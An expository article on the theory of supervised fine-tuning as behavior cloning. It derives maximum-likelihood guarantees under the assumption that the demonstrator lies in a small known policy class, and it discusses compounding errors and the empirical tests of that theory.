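# Supervised fine-tuning as imitation: the assumption that the demonstrator comes from a simple policy class

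## The problem of learning to answer from examples

Supervised fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers collect questions, pair each one with an example answer, and adjust the model to give those answers a higher probability. The person, group or other model that supplies these answers is the *demonstrator*. The training is a form of imitation, since the model receives only the demonstrator's answers, without scores or examples of wrong answers. The usual proof that such imitation yields good answers to questions outside the training set assumes that the demonstrator's way of answering belongs to a known and fairly small collection of possible ways. Researchers disagree about whether this assumption is reasonable for whoever writes answers for language models, and about how much one can prove without it.

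### What supervised fine-tuning does

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Before fine-tuning, it has learned only to continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), such a model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. After fine-tuning on questions and answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

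The "demonstrator" may be a pool of contractors or several language models at once. The recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, as Lambert describes it, used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3, a later model with a fully open recipe, used about a million, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

Take the question "Name a prime number between 10 and 20". Four answers are right: 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose the demonstrator wrote 13, and suppose the model writes this as three tokens: "1", "3" and a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, each one conditional on the tokens before it, then it gives the whole answer a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. In general, for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

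$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The loss, which training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of this probability. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) writes it token by token:

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

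In the example, the three terms are 0.51, 0.69 and 0.11, which add up to 1.31. If training raises the probability of the "3" from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.84. The formula is the same as in the model's earlier training on general text, except that developers usually leave the question's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

Minimising the total loss over all the examples means choosing the model that gives the observed answers the highest joint probability. Statisticians call this rule *maximum likelihood*, and researchers who study imitation call it *behavior cloning* with log loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it is also the basis of language modeling.

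The supervised fine-tuning loss does not depend on whether an answer is correct. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares it with the objective of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training raises the expected score from a function that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. Suppose two models both give the demonstrator's answer, 13, a probability of 0.05. One puts the remaining 0.95 on 17, which is also correct, and the other puts it on 15, which is incorrect. Both have a loss of about 3.00 on this example, although the first model is always right and the second is right one time in twenty. *RASFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning for reasoning, makes a similar point about longer answers, noting that an expert's written solution is only one possible path to the result.

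### The formal problem

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem precisely enough to prove results about it.

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each question $x$, a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ over answers. A language model is a policy. A demonstrator also has a policy, written $\tilde\pi$. A group counts as a single demonstrator. If three contractors each answer a random third of the questions, then $\tilde\pi$ is the average of their three policies. A *policy class*, $\Pi$, is the set of policies that the learner considers possible. For a neural network with a fixed architecture, it contains one policy for each setting of the weights.

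A *reward function* $r_\star(x, y)$ scores an answer to a question from 0 to 1. In the simplest case 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect. "Correct" here means deserving full credit, which is more than being true. "There are primes between 10 and 20" is a true sentence, but it does not name one and would score 0. The *correct-answer set* of a question contains every answer that earns full reward:

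$$\sigma_\star(x) = \{\, y : r_\star(x, y) = 1 \,\}.$$

If we ignore phrasing, the set of correct answers to the prime question is {11, 13, 17, 19}. In practice the set is larger, since "13", "Thirteen." and "One such number is 13" all deserve full credit. Joshi and colleagues observe that the set of fully correct solution texts for an International Mathematical Olympiad problem is unfathomably large, because solutions vary in approach and detail as well as in wording, spacing and punctuation.

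The *value* of a policy is its expected reward when the questions come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r_\star(x, y) \Big].$$

A policy's value is the average reward its answers earn over many randomly drawn questions. With 0-1 rewards, this is the policy's accuracy. A policy that answers the prime question with 11 four times in five, and with 15 otherwise, has a value of 0.8 on that question. An *optimal demonstrator* always gives an answer with the highest attainable reward. With 0-1 rewards, its value is 1 if every question has at least one correct answer.

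The learner receives $m$ examples. The questions $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$, and the demonstrator supplies one answer to each. The learner never sees a reward. From these pairs alone it must produce a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\tilde\pi) - \varepsilon.$$

If the demonstrator is right 90 per cent of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the learner has to be right at least 88 per cent of the time. An unlucky draw of examples could mislead any method, so the inequality only has to hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$ for some small $\delta$. The number of demonstrations needed to achieve this is the *sample complexity*.

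The inequality compares scores, so a learner can satisfy it with answers very different from the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues give imitation learning much the same aim, which is to perform close to the expert on a reward function that the learner does not observe. They also allow the expert to be suboptimal.

Joshi and colleagues hold that supervised fine-tuning addresses exactly this problem, which simplifies practice a little. Fine-tuning is usually the first of several stages, and Lambert describes its role as largely to teach the format of an answer and lay the base for following instructions. Preference training and reinforcement learning come afterwards and can make up for some noise in the examples, so a developer may accept a model that scores below its demonstrators at this stage. The formal problem also draws training and test questions from the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$,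 which developers can only approximate (Lambert advises choosing prompts close to the intended tasks). Still, the inequality defines success for a developer who does want good answers from demonstrations alone.

### Why a whole answer can count as one action

The definitions above treat an answer as a single choice, but the model produces it one token at a time. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes each step separately. The state is the question and the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token to the old state gives the new one. The reward is zero until the end marker, when the completed answer receives its score. This is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation.

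In most decision processes, the world can change between actions in ways the actor does not control. A driver, for example, cannot plan every turn of the wheel in advance because other cars may brake. But when a model writes a reply, only its own choices change the state. The state after ten tokens is the prompt plus those ten tokens, so choosing tokens one at a time is equivalent to drawing a complete answer from $\pi(y \mid x)$. *Back to Basics* (2024) concludes that the process reduces to two states, the prompt and the finished text, with one action between them. Joshi and colleagues extend the argument to every decision process with deterministic transitions, even if the learner does not know the transitions. The loss fits either description because the log probabilities of the tokens sum to the log probability of the whole answer.

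A decision problem with one step is a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler chooses among arms with different payoffs, and the context is whatever the gambler learns before choosing. Here the question is the context and each possible answer is an arm. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same framing for reinforcement learning, where the learner pulls an arm and sees its payoff. In supervised fine-tuning, the learner only sees which arm the demonstrator pulled. Suppose the learner would have answered 17 and the demonstrator wrote 11. Seeing 11 does not tell the learner whether 17, or another answer such as 15, is correct. Even if the learner knows that the demonstrator is always right, each example shows it one of possibly several correct answers and never an incorrect one.

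This simplification makes the number of actions very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, so a guarantee that required trying each action would be worthless. The simplification also suits a single reply better than a long exchange. If a user writes back or the model uses a search engine, the state includes text that the model did not choose and often could not have predicted. Lambert notes that one can then model the conversation as a process of several steps.

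### Three demonstrators who are always right

People can word the prime question in many ways, and each wording counts as a separate question $x$ with the same set of correct answers. A constant demonstrator answers 11 to every wording. A random demonstrator picks one of the four primes with equal probability. A habitual demonstrator follows a private habit that depends on the wording, so adding "please" or spelling out a numeral may change the answer for no reason that anyone else could state.

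| Wording of the question | Constant | Random | Habitual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a prime number between 10 and 20 | 11 | 11, 13, 17 or 19, each with probability 1/4 | 17 |
| Please name a prime number between 10 and 20 | 11 | the same | 13 |
| Which prime lies between 10 and 20? | 11 | the same | 19 |
| Give me a prime between ten and twenty | 11 | the same | 11 |

All three demonstrators have value 1. The constant demonstrator earns a reward of 1 on every wording. The random demonstrator's expected reward is 4 × ¼ × 1 = 1. The habitual demonstrator gives one correct answer to each wording, so it also earns 1. But their policies are very different. On the wording in the top row, the constant demonstrator answers 17 with probability 0, the random one with probability ¼ and the habitual one with probability 1.

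A learner that always answers 11 satisfies the inequality against each of them, with $\varepsilon = 0$. It copies the constant demonstrator exactly, so its log loss on that demonstrator's examples is zero, but it copies the others very poorly. On the random demonstrator's examples, its loss becomes infinite as soon as a 13 appears, because it gave 13 a probability of zero. An exact copy of the random demonstrator has an average loss of log 4, or about 1.39, but is no more accurate than the learner that always answers 11.

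The habitual demonstrator is hard to copy. A habit assigns one of four primes to each wording, so 50 wordings allow $4^{50}$ habits, or roughly $10^{30}$. If the demonstrator's habit follows no pattern, a learner that has seen the answers to 49 wordings can predict the fiftieth no better than chance. It doesn't need that prediction to answer correctly, because all four primes are correct answers.

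### Questions outside the examples

If a question appears among the examples, the learner can repeat an optimal demonstrator's answer and be certain of full reward. But value is an average over fresh draws from $\mathcal{D}$, and most of those may be new questions. Without a further assumption, the examples give no information about the answer to a new question. Suppose the learner has seen 1,000 questions with correct answers and now gets a new one with a million candidate answers. For each candidate, there is a reward function that agrees with all 1,000 examples and counts only that candidate as correct. Whatever method the learner uses, its chance of being right is at most one in a million under at least one of these reward functions. Knowing that the demonstrator never errs does not help, because all of these reward functions are consistent with that.

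To answer new questions, the learner needs an assumption that connects them to the old ones. The usual one, the *demonstrator class assumption*, is that the demonstrator's policy lies in a known policy class $\Pi$ of low complexity. Under this assumption, maximum likelihood comes with a guarantee. But demonstrators who are always right can require classes of different sizes. A class with one member is enough to contain the constant demonstrator, while a class sure to contain the habitual demonstrator must include every possible habit. Joshi and colleagues propose restricting the reward function instead and letting the demonstrator be arbitrary. The problem is to determine what one must assume about the demonstrator for the learner to succeed on questions it has not seen.

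## The standard guarantee for maximum likelihood

Under the demonstrator class assumption, the policy that maximum likelihood picks from $\Pi$ will probably answer new questions almost as well as the demonstrator. The proof is short and mostly consists of a standard statistical result about estimating an unknown distribution from samples. Foster and colleagues applied that result to imitation learning, and Joshi and colleagues restate it for question answering to compare it with their own method.

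### The premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The questions are independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$, and one fixed policy $\tilde\pi$ supplies an independent answer to each.
2. The policy $\tilde\pi$ is a member of $\Pi$.
3. The logarithm of the number of policies in $\Pi$, written $\log|\Pi|$, is small relative to the number of demonstrations $m$.
4. The learner finds a policy $\hat\pi$ in $\Pi$ whose likelihood on the examples is the highest in the class, or very nearly.
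5. The test questions also come from $\mathcal{D}$.

The conclusion is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the value of $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $m$ grows. None of the premises restricts the reward function. The learner needs no idea of what makes an answer correct, because $\hat\pi$ comes to resemble $\tilde\pi$ so closely that it does about as well under any reward function. (Whether the people and models who write training examples satisfy the premises is a separate question.)

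The class can be large because the guarantee depends on its size only through $\log|\Pi|$. With natural logarithms, a class of a million policies has $\log|\Pi| = 13.8$, and a class of a trillion has 27.6. But some classes are still too large. For the class of every possible habit of answering $N$ wordings of the prime question, $\log|\Pi|$ is about $1.39N$, so it grows in proportion to the number of wordings.

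### A distance between policies

The proof first shows that $\hat\pi$ is close to $\tilde\pi$, which requires a measure of distance. Each policy $\pi$ defines a distribution over pairs of questions and answers: draw $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$, then draw $y$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$. Call this distribution $P_\pi$, so that $P_\pi(x,y) = \mathcal{D}(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$. The *squared Hellinger distance* between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

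$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_z \left(\sqrt{P(z)} - \sqrt{Q(z)}\right)^2 = 2 - 2\sum_z \sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}.$$

The second form follows from multiplying out the square, because $P$ and $Q$ each sum to 1. The squared distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. For the random demonstrator, who gives each of the four primes with probability ¼, and a learner that always answers 11, the sum $\sum_z \sqrt{P(z)Q(z)}$ has a single nonzero term, $\sqrt{¼ \times 1} = ½$, so their squared distance is 1.

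Because of the square roots, a small difference between two probabilities adds much more to the squared distance when one of them is zero. Suppose a demonstrator always answers 17, and a learner answers 17 with probability 0.99 and 15 with probability 0.01. The squared distance is about 0.01. If the demonstrator instead gives 17 and 15 equally often, and the learner gives them with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51, the probabilities again differ by one percentage point, but the squared distance is only about 0.0001.

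### Why the best fit is close to the demonstrator

Take any policy $\pi$ in the class and compare its likelihood on the examples with the demonstrator's own. Let $Z_\pi$ be the square root of the ratio:

$$Z_\pi = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \sqrt{\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\tilde\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}}.$$

If $Z_\pi$ is at least 1, then $\pi$ fits the examples at least as well as the policy that produced them. A policy far from $\tilde\pi$ is very unlikely to fit them that well.

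To see why, start with a single example. Its question comes from $\mathcal{D}$ and its answer from $\tilde\pi$, so the expected value of one factor is

$$\sum_x \mathcal{D}(x) \sum_y \tilde\pi(y \mid x)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y \mid x)}} = \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\sum_y \sqrt{\pi(y \mid x)\,\tilde\pi(y \mid x)} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} D_H^2(P_\pi, P_{\tilde\pi}).$$

The more $\pi$ differs from the demonstrator, the further this expectation falls below 1. Because the examples are independent, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations. Writing $d_\pi^2$ for the squared distance between $P_\pi$ and $P_{\tilde\pi}$, and using the fact that $1-u \le e^{-u}$, we get

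$$\mathbb{E}[Z_\pi] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}d_\pi^2\right)^m \le e^{-m d_\pi^2/2}.$$

By *Markov's inequality*, a quantity that is never negative and has mean $\mu$ is at least 1 with probability at most $\mu$. So the probability that $\pi$ fits the examples at least as well as $\tilde\pi$ is at most $e^{-m d_\pi^2/2}$. For a policy at a squared distance of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, this bound is $e^{-50}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-22}$.

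That covers a policy picked in advance. The learner, however, picks its policy after looking at the examples, and in a big enough class some poor policy might fit them well by luck. The *union bound* deals with this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Call a policy distant if

$$d_\pi^2 > \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

For a distant policy, $e^{-m d_\pi^2/2}$ is less than $\delta/|\Pi|$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ such policies, so the probability that any of them fits as well as the demonstrator is at most $\delta$.

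Finally, $\tilde\pi$ is itself in $\Pi$, and $\hat\pi$ has the highest likelihood in $\Pi$, so $\hat\pi$ fits at least as well as $\tilde\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, $\hat\pi$ is not distant:

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\tilde\pi}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

Only this last step uses the premise that the demonstrator is in the class. Without that premise, the step fails because the best policy in $\Pi$ may fit worse than $\tilde\pi$.

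Foster and colleagues prefer the Hellinger distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because the resulting guarantee holds even though the log loss has no upper limit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average difference in log loss between a policy and the demonstrator, so it is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an answer that the demonstrator sometimes gives. The expected value of the square-root ratio, however, always lies between 0 and 1.

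The constant 2 is from Foster and colleagues. Joshi and colleagues use $6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/m$, from a more general theorem that also covers infinite classes and demonstrators outside $\Pi$. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) has a constant of 12. The dependence on $|\Pi|$ and $m$ is the same in all three. Joshi and colleagues also found a few slips in Foster and colleagues' proof of the general theorem, which compares the wrong pair of distributions, but they judge that the argument still holds.

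Two of the premises can be relaxed without weakening the guarantee much. First, if the learner's average log-likelihood per example falls short of the maximum by $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the proof above still works and the bound grows by $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. Second, $\Pi$ can be infinite, as it is for neural networks and other models with continuous weights. The bound then uses a *covering number* in place of $|\Pi|$, which is the number of policies needed so that every member of the class is close to one of them. For a linear model with $d$ adjustable parameters, the squared distance is then roughly $d/m$, up to logarithmic factors. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) add in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that an efficient algorithm can achieve this rate for such models, because the log-likelihood has a single peak that gradient ascent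 can find. The log-likelihood of a deep network does not have this shape, so near-exact maximisation has to be assumed there.

### From closeness to good answers

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the demonstrator is always right. Then $\tilde\pi$ gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. For a wrong answer $y$ to a question $x$, the term in the squared Hellinger distance is

$$\left(\sqrt{\mathcal{D}(x)\,\hat\pi(y \mid x)} - 0\right)^2 = \mathcal{D}(x)\,\hat\pi(y \mid x),$$

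which is the probability that this question comes up and the learner gives this wrong answer. Adding these terms over all wrong answers gives the learner's error rate. The remaining terms in the distance are squares and can't be negative, so the error rate is at most the whole squared distance:

$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\tilde\pi}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

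The same reasoning works for rewards between 0 and 1. The learner loses reward only when it gives a suboptimal answer, which an optimal demonstrator never does, and each such answer reduces the reward by at most 1. The reasoning also works for a demonstrator who makes mistakes but always gives the same answer to the same question. All other answers then have probability zero under the demonstrator, so the learner departs from the demonstrator's answer with probability at most $D_H^2$, and only these departures can make it score lower than the demonstrator.

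The learner's task is harder when the demonstrator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same question. Suppose the demonstrator answers 17 with probability 0.6 and 15 with probability 0.4. To satisfy the inequality, the learner must answer 17 with probability at least $0.6-\varepsilon$ if 17 is correct, and 15 with probability at least $0.4-\varepsilon$ if 15 is correct. If it has no information about which is correct, it must meet both conditions, so it has to reproduce the demonstrator's frequencies to within $\varepsilon$. This amounts to estimating the bias of a coin, where the typical error after $m$ tosses is about $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

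The general bound has this slower rate. Under any reward function between 0 and 1, two policies differ in value by at most their *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any set of outcomes. That distance is never more than the square root of $D_H^2$, so

$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The gap between $1/m$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$ is large in practice. For a class of a million policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest possible loss of value with the constants of Joshi and colleagues is as follows.

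| Demonstrations | Optimal demonstrator | Any demonstrator in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.324 |
| 10,000 | 0.0105 | 0.102 |
| 100,000 | 0.00105 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000105 | 0.010 |

With 10,000 demonstrations from someone who is always right, the learner is right at least 98.9 per cent of the time. If the demonstrator is right 90 per cent of the time, the learner is guaranteed to be right only about 80 per cent of the time, and reducing the loss relative to the demonstrator to one percentage point takes about a million demonstrations. The size of the policy class matters far less. Squaring it, from a million policies to a trillion, raises the figure of 0.0105 to only 0.0188.

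Most useful demonstrators are nearly always right, and for them the general bound is too pessimistic. Joshi and colleagues prove a version that moves smoothly between the two rates:

$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\Delta \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)\log m}{m}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible value, and $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. When $\Delta$ is near zero, the slow term nearly vanishes. A lemma that both groups use gives explicit constants, showing that the learner's shortfall is at most $2\Delta + D_H^2$. If the demonstrator errs 1 per cent of the time and $D_H^2$ is at most 0.0105, the learner errs at most about 3 per cent of the time. The square-root bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most about 11 per cent.

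### Long answers and compounding errors

The proof does not depend on the length of an answer. This is surprising, because for more than a decade the theory of imitation learning suggested that small errors compound over long sequences.

The worry goes back to a 2010 analysis by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, which Foster and colleagues take as their starting point. Suppose an expert, such as a driver, takes $T$ actions in a row, and a learner has a small chance $e$ of departing from the expert's choice at each step. After one departure, the learner may be in a situation the expert never encountered, so the examples contain no guidance for it and every later step could go wrong. The chance of departing at least once is about $Te$. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, a departure can lose up to $T$, so the expected loss can reach $T^2e$. With $e = 0.0001$, that is 25 points out of 500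 over 500 steps, and 100 out of 1,000 over 1,000 steps. The same could happen to a language model if an early departure leads to text unlike anything in its training examples.

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner can then practise recovering from its own mistakes. If one wrong action adds little loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss grows only in proportion to $T$. But DAgger needs an expert to be available throughout training, unlike behavior cloning, which needs only a stored set of examples.

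Foster and colleagues asked whether behavior cloning needs the factor of $T^2$. The old argument bounds the error rate per action, then converts that rate into lost reward. Neither step can be improved on its own, but the combined argument can, because the error rate per action doesn't show how errors are spread across answers. It doesn't distinguish a learner that makes one mistake in each of 100 answers from a learner that makes 100 mistakes in a single answer.

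The log losses at the separate steps of a sequence add up, just as they do for the tokens of an answer. Their sum is the negative log-likelihood of the whole sequence, apart from terms that describe how the world responds, which are the same for every policy. Minimising log loss is therefore maximum likelihood over sequences, and the proof above applies with a whole sequence in place of $y$. The bound on the squared distance is still $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/m$, with no factor of $T$.

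The conversion to reward also has to avoid the factor. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues look at the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a sequence. Imagine the two running side by side from the same start. Until they first disagree they are in the same situation, so this probability is the same whether one follows the learner's run or the expert's. The old argument had to pass from situations the expert meets to situations the learner meets, and paid for that with a factor of $T$. Here the passage costs nothing. If the total reward for a sequence is at most $B$, the learner's loss is at most

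$$\frac{8B\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

When each step can earn a reward of 1, $B$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly with length instead of quadratically. When only the finished answer earns a reward, as in question answering, $B$ is 1 and the loss does not grow with length.

The result is independent of the length $T$ only if $\log|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with $T$. This is plausible when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer language model does. If the learner had to pick a separate rule for each of 500 steps, with a million options each time, $\log|\Pi|$ would be $500 \times 13.8$, or about 6,900. In that case the old quadratic dependence on $T$ is correct for step-by-step rewards, and DAgger can do better than behavior cloning.

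The choice of loss matters less than this history might suggest. Foster and colleagues show that counting wrong actions gives a similar guarantee if every policy in the class is deterministic and one of them matches the expert exactly. The learner can then make zero errors on the training examples, which means it gets every training sequence right as well as every step. But if the learner misses the minimum by $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the reward it could lose grows by about $BT\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ when it counts wrong actions and by about $B\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ when it uses log loss. Log loss also handles experts whose choices are random.

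For a random expert, the bound depends on how much the expert's choices affect the reward it can expect. Foster and colleagues measure this with a variance, $\sigma^2$, and the slow term in their bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/m}$. For the demonstrator who picks one of the four primes at random, $\sigma^2$ is zero because every choice earns full reward, so the fast rate applies. The variance is at most $B^2$, so with a single reward for the finished answer, the bound again doesn't depend on length. With rewards at every step, however, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives rates of $T\log|\Pi|/m$ for deterministic experts and $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/m}$ for random ones. For random experts, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed loss therefore grows as $T^2$.

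The analysis also covers models that act over several turns. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes training a model to work in a computer's command line by imitating a stronger model, with the same log loss summed over the stronger model's actions. The computer's replies are part of the history, but they cancel in the likelihood comparison because the computer responds to a given command in the same way whoever types it. However, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* cites later work showing that log loss fails for deterministic experts whose actions vary continuously, such as the force on a robot's joint. Language models avoid this problem because their tokens come from a finite vocabulary.

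Foster and colleagues conclude that the compounding errors seen in practice may come from difficulties in learning the distribution well, such as the choice of architecture, data or optimisation. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, had suggested that these errors are a basic limit of models that generate one token at a time. Rohatgi and colleagues derive the same guarantee from the result for any score between 0 and 1, such as the correctness of a proof or program, but they show that the guarantee no longer holds when the demonstrator is outside the class.

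### Tests of the prediction about length

In four simulated tasks, Foster and colleagues tested whether length matters. For each task, they recorded the behavior of an expert neural network, then trained a second network on the recordings. The second network started from new random weights but had the same architecture, which guaranteed that the expert was in the learner's class. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at any length.

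The researchers varied the length of each run from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a stick figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and in BeamRider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemies. As runs got longer, the learner's loss relative to the expert stayed roughly constant in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. The researchers suggest that longer runs helped because each one contains more examples of what to do. In a third task, steering a car around obstacles, the loss rose slightly with length.

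The fourth task is the closest to language modeling. A small GPT-2-type transformer received a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and had to complete it so that every bracket closed in the right order. The answer scored 1 if the whole string was valid and 0 otherwise. The learner's loss clearly rose with length. Foster and colleagues explain this by the premise about $\log|\Pi|$. They argue that longer strings are harder to complete, so the expert is more complicated and the class has to be larger. As evidence, they computed a measure of complexity from the sizes of the expert's weights. This measure grew strongly with length in the bracket task and much less in the car task, where the loss also grew less.

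This explanation fits the theory, but the measure is only a rough proxy for the complexity of a class, and the experiment did not vary length and complexity separately. The evidence that performance is independent of length is therefore strongest in the two tasks where the expert stayed the same. The paper's introduction describes performance in the language task as largely independent of length, but the results reported later are less favourable.

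The experiments also give little evidence that log loss beats its alternatives in practice. Training on squared error worked about as well in Walker2d and the car task. The experiments do support using Hellinger distance. During one Walker2d training run, the estimated Hellinger distance from the expert tracked the learner's reward closely under either loss. Squared error on held-out data was a worse guide, since policies with nearly the same error earned quite different rewards.

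### In what sense maximum likelihood is optimal

Joshi and colleagues call maximum likelihood *minimax optimal* when $\Pi$ is small. A method is minimax optimal if its worst case over the possible demonstrators, reward functions and distributions of questions is at least as good as any other method's, usually up to a constant factor.

A simple example shows why the fast rate can't be improved in general. Suppose there are $k$ rare questions, each with probability $1/m$, and each has two possible answers, of which only the demonstrator's is correct. The class contains every combination of answers, so it has $2^k$ members and $\log|\Pi|$ is about $0.69k$. Each rare question is missing from the $m$ examples with probability about 0.37, and the learner then has to guess and is wrong half the time. Its expected loss is therefore about $0.18k/m$, which is proportional to $\log|\Pi|/m$. No method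 can avoid this loss, because the examples contain no information about the missing questions.

Foster and colleagues prove similar limits for sequences. They construct a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate policies. When each step can earn a reward, every method loses at least a constant times $T/m$ on average in this problem, even if it can question the expert during training. For random experts, they construct a problem in which every method has at least a one-in-eight chance of losing a constant times $\sqrt{\sigma^2/m}$ or more. Since $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $T^2$, no method can avoid the quadratic dependence on length when the expert is random.

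These results concern the hardest problems for a class of a given size, and many problems are easier. If $\Pi$ contains only "always answer 11" and "always answer 13", one example identifies the demonstrator and the learner's loss is zero, whereas the general bound is 0.74 even with ten examples. The results also don't rule out better methods when the learner receives other kinds of information. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* argues for on-policy distillation when expert feedback is noisy. In this method, the expert gives feedback on the learner's own attempts.

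Foster and colleagues give an example in which a learner needs far fewer demonstrations if it can query the expert. The expert acts twice. Its first action follows a complicated random pattern, so any class that contains the expert has a $\log|\Pi|$ of order $N$, where $N$ can be arbitrarily large. Its second action is simple and can make up for a poor first one. A learner that has only recorded examples and must choose a policy from the class needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $N$ to do reasonably well. A learner that can ask the expert what to do after its own first action needs only a handful, however large $N$ is, because it can ignore the complicated pattern and learn the second action.

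## What it means for a demonstrator to come from a simple class

The demonstrator class assumption combines two of the premises above, *membership* ($\tilde\pi$ is in $\Pi$) and *smallness* ($\log|\Pi|$ is small relative to $m$). Each is easy to satisfy alone, since the class of all policies contains every demonstrator and a class with only one policy has $\log|\Pi| = 0$.

The developer also has to fix $\Pi$ before seeing the examples. Otherwise the developer could always choose the class whose only member is the demonstrator, but that would require already knowing the demonstrator's policy. A demonstrator is therefore simple only relative to a class that someone could have written down in advance.

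### How membership and smallness conflict

Suppose a demonstrator answers the prime question by a habit that depends on $k$ yes-or-no features of the wording, such as whether the question contains "please" or spells out the numerals. There are $2^k$ combinations of features, and a habit assigns one of four primes to each, so the class $\Pi$ of all such habits has $4^{2^k}$ members and $\log|\Pi|$ is about $1.39 \times 2^k$.

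The developer doesn't know how many features the demonstrator's policy uses. Allowing more features makes the class more likely to contain that policy, because a class that allows up to ten features includes every policy that uses five. But the larger class weakens the guarantee. The values below show the bound $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/m$ for $m = 10{,}000$ demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Features the habit may use | Logarithm of the class size | Bound on the error rate |
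|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 44 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 355 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 1,420 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 5,678 | 1.14 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless with 12 features. A developer who assumes the demonstrator uses at most five features gets a strong guarantee, but loses it if the demonstrator's real habit depends on a sixth. Joshi and colleagues argue that this choice is especially hard for language model answers. To define a class that is small and still contains the demonstrator, the developer would have to model how particular students write out their solutions to maths problems, not just what makes a solution correct.

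### The size of a neural network's class

To count the policies in a neural network's class, one can count the settings of its weights. A weight stored in 32 bits has at most $2^{32}$ possible values, so $N$ weights have at most $2^{32N}$ settings. Joshi and colleagues use this count for networks that compute rewards, and the arithmetic is the same for policies. In natural logarithms,

$$\log|\Pi| \le 32N \times 0.693 \approx 22.2N.$$

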